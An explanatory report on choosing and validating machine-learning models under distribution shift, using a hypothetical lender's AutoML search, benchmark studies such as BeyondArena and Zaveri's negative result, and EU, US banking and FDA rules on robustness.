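*Beyond IID* presents BeyondArena, a benchmark that covers random, temporal and grouped tasks. The team examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142. They rejected most of the others because they were duplicates, didn't represent a real application, or weren't collected for prediction. For each dataset, they chose a test that matched its use. Temporal tasks had several cutoff dates, each with at least half of the data available for training.

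The comparison covered 11 models: a linear model, five kinds of tree ensemble, two neural networks and three tabular foundation models. Each of the eight traditional models was run with 25 random settings, the best of which could be combined into an ensemble. The foundation models were run as released, without tuning. The selection folds always matched the test split, so grouped tasks had grouped folds and temporal tasks had folds made of time blocks.

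The foundation models did best on small datasets and random splits. At least one of them beat every traditional model on half of the datasets and matched the best traditional model on another 20%. The traditional models clearly won on the remaining 42.

The foundation models also trailed on temporal data overall, but dataset size explains most of the gap. Among the temporal datasets, 57% had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. When the researchers accounted for several properties at once, only large size and grouped splits were significantly linked to worse results for the foundation models. Several of the researchers develop those models, so the finding goes against their own interest.

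A lender predicting for entirely new borrowers might therefore need a different type of model from a lender scoring past loans, even if both use the same table. To see whether a random split would reveal this, the team ran six models on two grouped datasets with both kinds of test split. They compared the model rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

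On a dataset about which molecules smell of musk, τ was 0.60, so about one pair in five changed places. Nearly every model made almost no errors on the random split, so there was little to separate good models from bad ones. On a dataset about how long algorithms take to solve logic problems, τ was 0.49, so about a quarter of the pairs changed places. The team picked these two datasets as examples, so the results show that a random split can distort a ranking badly, but not how often it does.

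In a separate test more directly relevant to AutoML, the researchers kept the realistic test data but let the search choose settings on random folds. They ran it on the non-random datasets, with only three models (a linear model, LightGBM and ExtraTrees, a relative of random forests) and one test split per dataset.

Matching folds clearly improved the average results for the linear model and LightGBM, but barely for ExtraTrees. The ranking of the three models did not change (τ = 1.00). In a more detailed comparison, the only change was that a tuned ExtraTrees ensemble beat an untuned LightGBM only when the folds were random.

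Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so an unchanged ranking is weak evidence that folds don't matter for choosing between types of model. The gains came from using grouped folds to choose better settings within each type, which takes no more training runs than using random folds.

When every row had its own outcome, the team deleted the column that identified the group, so that models could not memorise it. Keeping the column substantially changed the ranking of seven models (τ = 0.43) and usually worsened the results, though TabPFN-2.6 improved. A lender that declares the borrower number as a group in AutoGluon should therefore check whether the models do better without it as an input.

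### Weighting selection data towards a known target

Sometimes the lender knows how its mix of applicants will change. If it has signed a deal with a platform for freelancers and expects half of next year's applicants to be self-employed, it can apply the importance weights from the earlier stress test during the search.

With these weights, candidate B has a lower error rate than candidate A, so the search keeps B. AutoGluon can select models this way if the user supplies a column of weights and turns on weighted evaluation. It then picks the best model by a weighted version of the chosen metric.

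Weighting takes almost no extra computation, but it makes the scores noisier. The weights nearly double the standard error of A's measured error rate, so among hundreds of candidates, chance improves the luckiest one's score by nearly twice as much, which makes overtuning worse. If the target contains many applicants of a kind that is rare in the old data, like the couriers in the earlier example, the search may choose a candidate because it happened to be right about five people.

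### Choosing a model for each new batch

The lender may have the new applications but not know how the new applicants differ. Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *Transductive Model Selection Under Prior Probability Shift*, choose a model separately for each batch of unlabelled cases:

1. Train every candidate on part of the labelled data and store them all.
2. On the rest of the labelled data, prepare a method for estimating each candidate's accuracy on cases without outcomes.
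3. When a batch arrives, estimate every candidate's accuracy on it.
4. Label the batch with the candidate that has the highest estimate.

Their estimates assume label shift, under which a model still classifies the same share of defaulters correctly, and the same share of repayers. A model's accuracy at default rate d is then

accuracy = d × (share of defaulters flagged) + (1 − d) × (share of repayers passed)

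Two invented models show why the best choice depends on d.

| | Defaulters flagged | Repayers passed | Accuracy when 10% default | Accuracy when 20% default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient model | 20% | 99% | 91.1% | 83.2% |
| Strict model | 60% | 94% | 90.6% | 87.2% |

The lenient model performs better on the old loans, but the strict one is better when more than about 11% of applicants default. The lender can work out the new default rate from the share of applicants that the strict model flags, as it could from the share with a recent missed payment. Volpi and colleagues use a more elaborate estimator, but it relies on the same assumption.

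They tested the method on 29 public datasets, with four types of model and many settings for each. For every dataset they drew 1,000 batches of 100 cases, with the share of each class chosen at random. Average accuracy was 0.771, compared with 0.745 when they chose one model on ordinary selection data. The two approaches did about equally well when the class shares had barely changed, and the method's advantage grew with the size of the shift.

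Much of the average gain came from a few datasets. On the German credit data, the ordinary method scored 0.496 and the new one 0.769, a gap that accounts for about a third of the overall difference. The ordinary method had chosen a model that apparently gave nearly everyone the same label. Such a model can look accurate when most borrowers repay, but it is right only half the time on average when the share of defaulters is random. On a wine-quality dataset, the new method did worse, scoring 0.349 against 0.423.

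Random class shares also produce far larger shifts than most lenders will see, since a lender with a 10% default rate would rarely receive a batch in which 70% default. If the new applicants differ in a way that isn't label shift, the method can choose the wrong model without any warning. In the missed-payments example, the default rate could have been either 10.8% or 20%. The strict model is better at 20%, but the lenient one is still slightly better at 10.8%.

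The extra computation is modest, because an ordinary search trains the candidates anyway. The organisational burden may be greater, because the lender has to collect applications into batches before deciding on them, and a validator has to approve every model the system might switch to.

### Scoring candidates on altered data

A lender with no information about the future can still test each candidate model on damaged or altered copies of the selection data. A validator would run the same tests on a finished model, but here they influence which model the tool returns.

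The most developed example comes from images. Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024), in *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, sorted 76 standard ways of altering a picture into ten groups. They made ten copies of every image used for model selection, altering each copy with a random method from a different group. They then used these copies to choose among 4,500 trained models, across seven combinations of dataset and network type. The test images came from different conditions than the training images, such as sketches for a model trained on photographs.

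The chosen models averaged over 98% of the accuracy that the researchers could have had by choosing on the test images themselves. Compared with ordinary selection images, the relative gain was 15.4% for choosing among training methods but only 1.6% for tuning the learning rate. (A relative gain of 15.4% would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 58%.)

The methods differed in ways that affect robustness. For example, some trained on outlines of the objects as well as on the photographs. Models trained with different learning rates probably differ much less in robustness, so better selection data made less difference. An AutoML search that compares linear models, trees and neural networks may offer enough variety for the selection method to help, but Efthymiadis and colleagues did not test it on tabular data.

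When a method trained on altered images, they used five of the ten groups for training and the other five for selection, then swapped the two halves and averaged the scores. This doubles the training runs but prevents a candidate from winning just because it trained on the kinds of damage used to judge it.

For tabular data, the user must also decide how much weight to give the altered copies. Suppose one candidate relies heavily on the debt column and errs on 9.0% of normal files and 14% of files from a month when the join failed. Another errs on 9.3% and 10%. A search that weights the two error rates equally would choose the second candidate, which averages 9.65% against 11.5% for the first.

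But equal weights amount to assuming that the join fails half the time. If it fails in one month out of 20, the first candidate is still slightly better, at 9.25% against 9.34%. The second is better only if the join fails more than about 7% of the time. The lender can look up how often its joins have failed, so this fault is a better basis for a score than an imagined one.

### A second objective or a limit

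A search can record two measures for each candidate instead of combining everything into one score. The table adds two invented candidates to A and B.

| Candidate | Overall error | Error on the worst segment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0% | 25% |
| C | 9.1% | 22% |
| B | 9.2% | 14% |
| D | 9.4% | 18% |

D is worse than B on both measures, so there is no reason to choose it. The other three form the Pareto front. A candidate is on the front if no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. By choosing B over A, the lender accepts a slightly higher overall error in exchange for a much lower error on the self-employed. A search that ranks by overall error alone returns A and may never show the user B.

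The lender could choose from the front by rejecting every candidate that errs on more than 20% of any named segment. This limit eliminates A and C and leaves B, which reverses the original choice. With a limit of 23%, the lender would select C. With a limit of 10%, no candidate would qualify, and the lender would learn that it needs better data or a different model. A user could already set such a limit in FLAML.

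The other common approach is a weighted sum:

score = α × overall error + (1 − α) × worst-segment error

B beats A once the second measure gets more than about 2% of the weight. C doesn't win for any α, because it lies above the straight line between A and B on a plot of the two errors. Limits are also easier to explain to a validator, since "no segment above 20%" has a clearer meaning than "α = 0.8".

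Small or numerous segments cause the same problems here as in slice tests, so the lender should limit the search to a few important ones. It should also keep separate test data, since the search will tend to find candidates that did well on those segments by chance.

### A parallel from fairness

Researchers have tested two-objective searches more thoroughly for fairness than for robustness. The problems are similar because fairness measures also compare a model's behaviour across groups. *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (Simões and Correia, 2026) used an AutoML tool based on a genetic algorithm to build complete pipelines for census, credit-card and bank-marketing data. One version of the search optimised only predictive performance, while the other gave performance a weight of 0.8 and fairness a weight of 0.2.

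The fairness score averaged three gaps between groups defined by characteristics such as age and sex: how often the model gave a positive prediction, how often it was right for people with the same true outcome, and how well it ranked people. The researchers gave the tool 30 minutes per search and ran 150 searches per dataset for each version.

On average, the fairness measures improved by 14.5% and the performance measures fell by 9.4%, but the results differed widely between datasets. On the census data, the gap in positive predictions shrank by only 4%, while performance fell by 1% to 5%, depending on the measure. On the credit-card data, that gap shrank by 30%, but the share of positive cases the models found fell from 37% to 26% and AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.72. The gap in ranking quality grew on two of the three datasets.

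Part of the improvement may come from making fewer positive predictions. The gap between groups tends to shrink as a model flags fewer people, and it disappears if the model flags nobody. Simões and Correia added the share of positives found to their performance score to prevent this, but that share still fell on all three datasets. A robustness objective that rewards a small drop in performance has the same weakness. A limit on the worst segment's actual error avoids the problem, because a bad model can't meet it.

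The fairness-aware search also chose simpler models, such as logistic regression, more often and used about 36% less data. According to Simões and Correia, other teams had already added fairness to the search as a constraint or as one of several objectives, but mostly while tuning a single type of model. This work shows that a search responds to a second objective and that the trade-off can be large, but it doesn't show that a worst-segment limit would help after a real shift.

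### A robustness rule that did not transfer

*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, November 2026) reports the most careful negative result. It tests an idea similar to leave-one-site-out testing. If a model will face a new kind of data, the search might do well to prefer settings that work well on each existing kind when that kind is left out of training.

Zaveri compared 64 settings of one pretrained image network. The usual approach, pooled validation, scores each setting on held-out images from all the known domains mixed together and keeps the best. The robustness rule worked as follows:

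1. Keep the 16 settings with the best pooled scores.
2. For each of these, leave out one known domain, train on the others and measure accuracy on the domain left out. Repeat for every known domain.
3. Choose the setting with the highest average accuracy minus the standard deviation across domains, which penalises uneven results.

Zaveri designed the rule on two benchmarks, knowing how all 64 settings performed on the target domains, and fixed it before training on two new benchmarks. One has photographs from wildlife cameras in four places, and the other has images of the interiors of ten car models. Each place or car model in turn served as the unseen target.

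| New benchmark | Change in accuracy against pooled validation (percentage points) | Targets improved | Targets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | +0.444 | 2 | 2 |
| Car interiors | −0.251 | 3 | 7 |
| Both, weighted equally | +0.097 | 5 | 9 |

The 95% interval for the combined gain runs from −0.685 to +0.960 points, so the rule could plausibly hurt or help. Weighting the 14 targets equally changes the sign of the estimate, giving an average gain of about −0.05 points.

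In all 14 cases, Zaveri's rule chose a setting with a better robustness score on the known domains than the pooled choice, as intended. Only five of those settings also beat the pooled choice on the target, so the score was a poor measure of robustness.

In an earlier experiment, Zaveri tried a different rule that gave extra weight to the worst left-out domain. It lowered accuracy on product reviews by 0.344 points (interval −0.651 to −0.045) and made no clear difference on a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

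The rule also takes a lot of computation. With three random seeds, pooled validation needs 64 × 3 = 192 training runs per target. On the car images, each of the 16 finalists needs another 9 × 3 runs, one for each combination of known domain and seed. These 432 extra runs bring the total to 624, more than three times as many as pooled validation needs.

Zaveri suggests several possible reasons for the failure, none of them tested. The known domains may not differ from each other in the same ways that they differ from the target. A model trained with one domain left out also has less varied training data than the final model (two places instead of three for the wildlife images), so the best settings for one may not suit the other. And a standard deviation computed from three domains is very noisy.

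The study covers one network, short training runs and image data. It doesn't show that such rules fail in general, or that pooled validation is good enough.

### When a different score should help

BeyondArena found gains from matched folds and Zaveri found none, possibly because random folds distorted validation more in BeyondArena. In grouped data, random folds cause leakage that favours models that memorise, as in the mine-positioning study, and matched folds correct this systematic error. Pooled validation on separate images has less of this leakage, so Zaveri's rule had less to correct.

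The candidates also have to differ enough for a better choice to matter. On the two benchmarks where Zaveri measured all 64 settings on the targets, the best setting beat the pooled choice by 0.94 points on average, which is the most any selection rule could have gained. On the wildlife images, the accuracy of one setting typically varied by 2.3 points from one random seed to the next. Even after averaging over five seeds, the difference between two equally good settings would have a standard error of about 1.4 points if the runs were independent. With that much noise, the choice between settings less than a point apart will often depend on luck.

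The lender's choice between A and B is easier because their error rates on self-employed applicants differ by 11 points. With 200 such loans, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the search would almost always identify B as better for this group. If the error rates were 16% and 14% instead, the search would rank the candidates wrongly nearly three times in ten.

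The selection data also has to be able to represent the change. Reweighting old loans or damaging copies of them cannot reproduce a concept shift, so a selection rule based on those loans adds noise and computation but no information, unless earlier years contain a similar change.

A lender can also overtune its choice of selection rule. After the main test, Zaveri tried nine alternatives to pooled validation on all four benchmarks, and none met the standard set for further testing. When Zaveri chose a rule on three benchmarks and applied it to the fourth, accuracy was on average 0.425 points lower than with pooled validation. A lender that tries several robustness rules on its old loans should therefore test the one it picks on a later period that it didn't use to make the choice.

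## Deciding whether a model is robust enough to release

Testing gives a validator many measurements, such as the model's errors on later loans, on a region left out of training, with a column missing, and with a different mix of applicants. To decide whether to release the model, the lender needs a reference to compare each measurement with, and limits that it set before seeing the results.

### Comparing a model with a baseline and with itself

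The lender can compare a model's performance after a shift with that of a simple alternative, or with the same model's performance without the shift. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) call the first comparison quality and the second stability. They defined both for models that predict where vehicles will move next, to help self-driving cars.

The team split about 45,000 driving scenes from a public Waymo dataset in three ways, each time holding out unusual scenes for testing. The first test set had the scenes with the most bystanders, whom the team then deleted. The second had the scenes with the highest safety risk, and the third had those with unusual road layouts. The team trained four neural networks on each split and on a random split with no shift. The baseline was a small network that received only the vehicle's own past path, with no map and no other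 traffic.

Both scores use the same ratio:

ratio = reference error / model's error

A ratio above 1 means the model does better than the reference. The reference is the baseline's error on the same scenes when measuring quality, and the model's own error under the random split when measuring stability. Navarro and colleagues calculate the ratio once on familiar scenes and once on shifted ones, take the geometric mean (the square root of the two ratios' product), and average the results over five measures of error.

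One of these measures is the distance between a vehicle's true final position and the closest of six predicted ones. In the bystander test, a network called Wayformer was off by 2.43 metres on familiar scenes and 2.94 on shifted ones. The baseline was off by 11.36 and 12.76 metres. Dividing the baseline's errors by Wayformer's gives quality ratios of 4.68 and 4.33, with a geometric mean of 4.51. Under the random split, Wayformer was off by 2.31 and 2.33 metres. Dividing these errors by its errors in the bystander test gives stability ratios of 0.95 and 0.79, with a geometric mean of 0.87.

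The table averages each model's results over the three shifts.

| Model | Quality | Stability | Final position error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 | 2.7 m |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 | 3.4 m |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 | 3.6 m |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 | 4.7 m |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.03 | 10.6 m |

The baseline is by far the worst model, and it is the most stable because it predicts so poorly under normal conditions that a shift can hardly make its predictions worse.

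The scores have other weaknesses. Stability compares errors on different scenes, so a model can score above 1 because its test scenes were easier. The team also trained each model only once per split and attributed all the differences between splits to the shift, but the results of D'Amour and colleagues suggest that some of those differences may come from the random starting point of training.

Averaging five measures can also hide a failure on the most important one. In the safety-risk test, Wayformer's predicted paths came within 25 centimetres of another road user in 6.6% of the shifted scenes, compared with 5.3% for the baseline and 3.2% for AutoBot.

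### The same comparison for loans

Suppose the lender's analysts have used the old loans to fit a simple scorecard, which adds up points for income, debts and missed payments. It is wrong about 9% of salaried applicants and 18% of self-employed ones. The table compares it with candidates A and B from the AutoML search, with quality based only on errors after the shift.

| | Error now (20% self-employed) | Error at 50% self-employed | Stability | Quality after the shift |
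|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 10.8% | 13.5% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Candidate A | 9.0% | 15.0% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Candidate B | 9.2% | 11.0% | 0.84 | 1.23 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.27 |

Stability alone doesn't justify releasing a model, since predicting by coin toss is perfectly stable. A combined score can also hide a model's weakness after a shift. Relative to the scorecard, model A's quality is 1.20 before the shift and 0.90 after it. The geometric mean is 1.04, so A appears to beat the scorecard even though it is worse after the shift.

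The lender should therefore look at quality after the shift separately from stability when deciding whether to release a model. Stability is still useful as a warning, since a score of 0.60 shows that A's good result depends heavily on the mix of applicants staying the same.

### Setting limits from the cost of errors

To set limits, the lender has to put a price on each kind of mistake. Suppose it loses 5,000 when it approves someone who defaults, and misses out on 1,000 in profit when it rejects someone who would have repaid. Suppose also that 6% of salaried applicants and 26% of self-employed ones default, so the overall rate is 10% at the present mix.

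| Per 100 applicants | Defaulters approved | Repayers rejected | Cost per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, salaried | 2 | 3 | 130 |
| A, self-employed | 10 | 15 | 650 |
| Scorecard, salaried | 3 | 6 | 210 |
| Scorecard, self-employed | 8 | 10 | 500 |

The lender can set an absolute limit on the cost of mistakes at the point where lending to a group stops being profitable. Of 100 self-employed applicants, 74 would repay, so a perfect model would earn 740 per applicant. If staff and other overheads come to 150 per applicant, mistakes can cost at most 590. Model A's mistakes cost 650, so it would lose an average of 60 per self-employed applicant.

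A relative limit comes from comparing the model with the alternative, because a complicated model that costs more than the scorecard isn't worth releasing. If s is the self-employed share, A costs 130 + 520s per applicant and the scorecard costs 210 + 290s, so A costs more once s exceeds about 35%. Decision-makers will find this threshold more useful than a pass or fail at 50%, because they may know whether the share is likely to reach 35%.

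For a pipeline fault, the limit depends on how long the fault lasts. If the lender scores 1,000 applicants a week, normally finds a failed join within two weeks, and will accept a loss of 200,000 per incident, the fault can add at most 100 to the cost per applicant.

The lender also has to decide how to treat uncertainty. Expensive mistakes are rare, so the estimate of average cost is imprecise. If the test included only 200 self-employed applicants, A's cost of 650 would have a 95% interval of about 440 to 860, too wide to tell whether A meets the limit of 590. With 4,000 applicants, the interval would be about 600 to 700. A cautious lender passes a model only if the whole interval is within the limit. Models will then often fail on small groups for lack of data, so the lender should work out how many cases it needs before testing.

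It should also write the limits down before testing. Once everyone knows that A costs 650, a limit of 700 is easy to justify.

### What to do when a model fails

A model that performs worse than the scorecard under ordinary conditions should go back to its developers. If a model fails only in some conditions, the lender has other choices.

The lender can restrict the model to the cases where it passed, but only if the lender can recognise the other cases when scoring them. It can exclude an employment type on which the model fails, because employment type is in the file, but it can't exclude people whose employers are about to close, because it can't identify them.

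A fallback rule takes over when the lender detects a condition the model can't handle, such as a failed join. The fallback needs testing too. The scorecard, for example, uses debts, so it would be a poor substitute when the debt feed fails.

Releasing a model and monitoring it is suitable for changes that no test can simulate, especially concept shift, if the possible loss before anyone notices is tolerable. Suppose A starts to approve four defaulters per 100 salaried applicants instead of two, which costs the lender an extra 100 per applicant on average. At 800 salaried applicants a week, the lender would lose about 4.2 million in the 12 months before the first of those loans could count as defaulted. It could reduce that loss by watching for early missed payments, or by letting the model decide only some applications at first.

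### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act classes credit assessment as a high-risk use, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve backup or fail-safe plans. Providers must reduce the risk of feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release.

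Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no robustness test or threshold. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article does not require them to declare its robustness. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* suggests reports of tests under difficult conditions as evidence of compliance, but this is a German research institute's interpretation.

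These requirements don't yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit assessment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A system already in use by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended text doesn't specify whether retraining a loan model every year would count as a significant change.

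Much of the Federal Reserve guidance for American banks, described in the first section, concerns robustness, though it does not use the word. Its examples of tests include using out-of-time data, comparing alternative methods and critically examining data quality. Each bank sets its own performance thresholds. If a model persistently falls outside them, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it. The guidance also mentions overlays, which are corrections to a model's output. A bank that urgently needs a model before validation is complete should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

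The guidance isn't binding, but supervisors can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management. The April 2026 revision also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC and the two other agencies behind the guidance plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed procedure for models that change after approval. Changing an approved medical device generally requires a new application. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and validate them, and assesses their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need new applications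 for the changes in the plan.

According to the device-design firm StarFish Medical, the plan must include acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets beforehand. A change that can't meet them needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA therefore reviews these criteria before the manufacturer has results it could fit them to. The agency's summary describes the aim as safety and effectiveness and doesn't mention robustness. Its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025. The agency has made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

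| | Names robustness | Prescribes a test | Who sets the limits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | No | The provider, until standards exist | Binding, but not yet applicable to high-risk systems |
| US banking guidance | No | No, but gives examples | The bank | Current, not enforceable |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Not in its summary | No, the manufacturer proposes its own | The manufacturer, with FDA review | Final, not binding |

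None of these texts has separate requirements for models built with AutoML. The July 2026 regulation lists technology codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, with entries for systems that process structured data and systems that learn from their environment, but none for how developers chose the model. An FDA plan must state whether updates will happen automatically, but this requirement concerns how updates reach the devices.

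The general rules can still be harder to meet with AutoML. Under the banking guidance, a validator examines the key modelling choices and the reasons for them, but an AutoML tool makes many of those choices because one score was slightly higher than another. When a model's construction is hard to assess, the guidance allows the validator to rely more on comparisons with other models. A manufacturer that wants to repeat an open-ended AutoML search every month may struggle to get the FDA to accept its plan. StarFish Medical warns that the agency is unlikely to authorise changes without clear boundaries.

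The banking guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and it doesn't address AI agents that write the code for ordinary loan models. Presumably it covers the model in that case but not the agent.

### A decision on the lender's model

The lender's AutoML tool returned candidate A. The developers trained it on loans issued through 2022, and the validator tests it on 20,000 loans issued in 2024, including 4,000 to self-employed borrowers. The lender set its limits on cost per applicant beforehand.

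| Test | Limit | Scorecard | Candidate A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present mix of applicants | No more than the scorecard | 268 | 234 | Pass |
| Self-employed applicants only | 590 | 500 | 650 | Fail |
| Half of applicants self-employed | No more than the scorecard | 355 | 390 | Fail |
| Failed join, half of debts recorded as zero | 100 above A's normal cost | Not needed | 61 above | Pass |

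If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, A's advantage of 34 at the present mix has a margin of error of about 19, so the advantage is unlikely to be luck. Both failures come from the self-employed, whose employment type is recorded in every file.

The validator therefore approves A for salaried applicants only, and the lender uses the scorecard for the self-employed. This combination costs 204 per applicant at the present mix, less than either model alone. If half of the applicants were self-employed, it would cost 315, still less than the 355 for the scorecard alone.

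The approval covers only the version of A that the validator tested, so if the AutoML tool refits A on newer loans, the new version needs its own test. It also covers only applicants who meet the lender's old lending policy, because the test loans include nobody the lender used to reject.

The lender will also track early missed payments on the loans A approves for salaried applicants. A now approves two salaried defaulters per 100 applicants, and its cost would reach the scorecard's current 210 if that number rose to 3.6. The lender sets its alarm at the level of missed payments that has usually led to three salaried defaulters per 100 applicants. If the alarm goes off, the lender will score the same recent loans with both models before replacing A, since whatever made A worse may have made the scorecard worse too.

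Meanwhile, the developers can repeat the search with a limit on errors among the self-employed, which may lead them to B. B's error rate of 14% on that group comes from the selection data, so it may be too low. The validator will need to test B on other loans, such as those issued in 2025, because the developers now know how A did on the 2024 ones.
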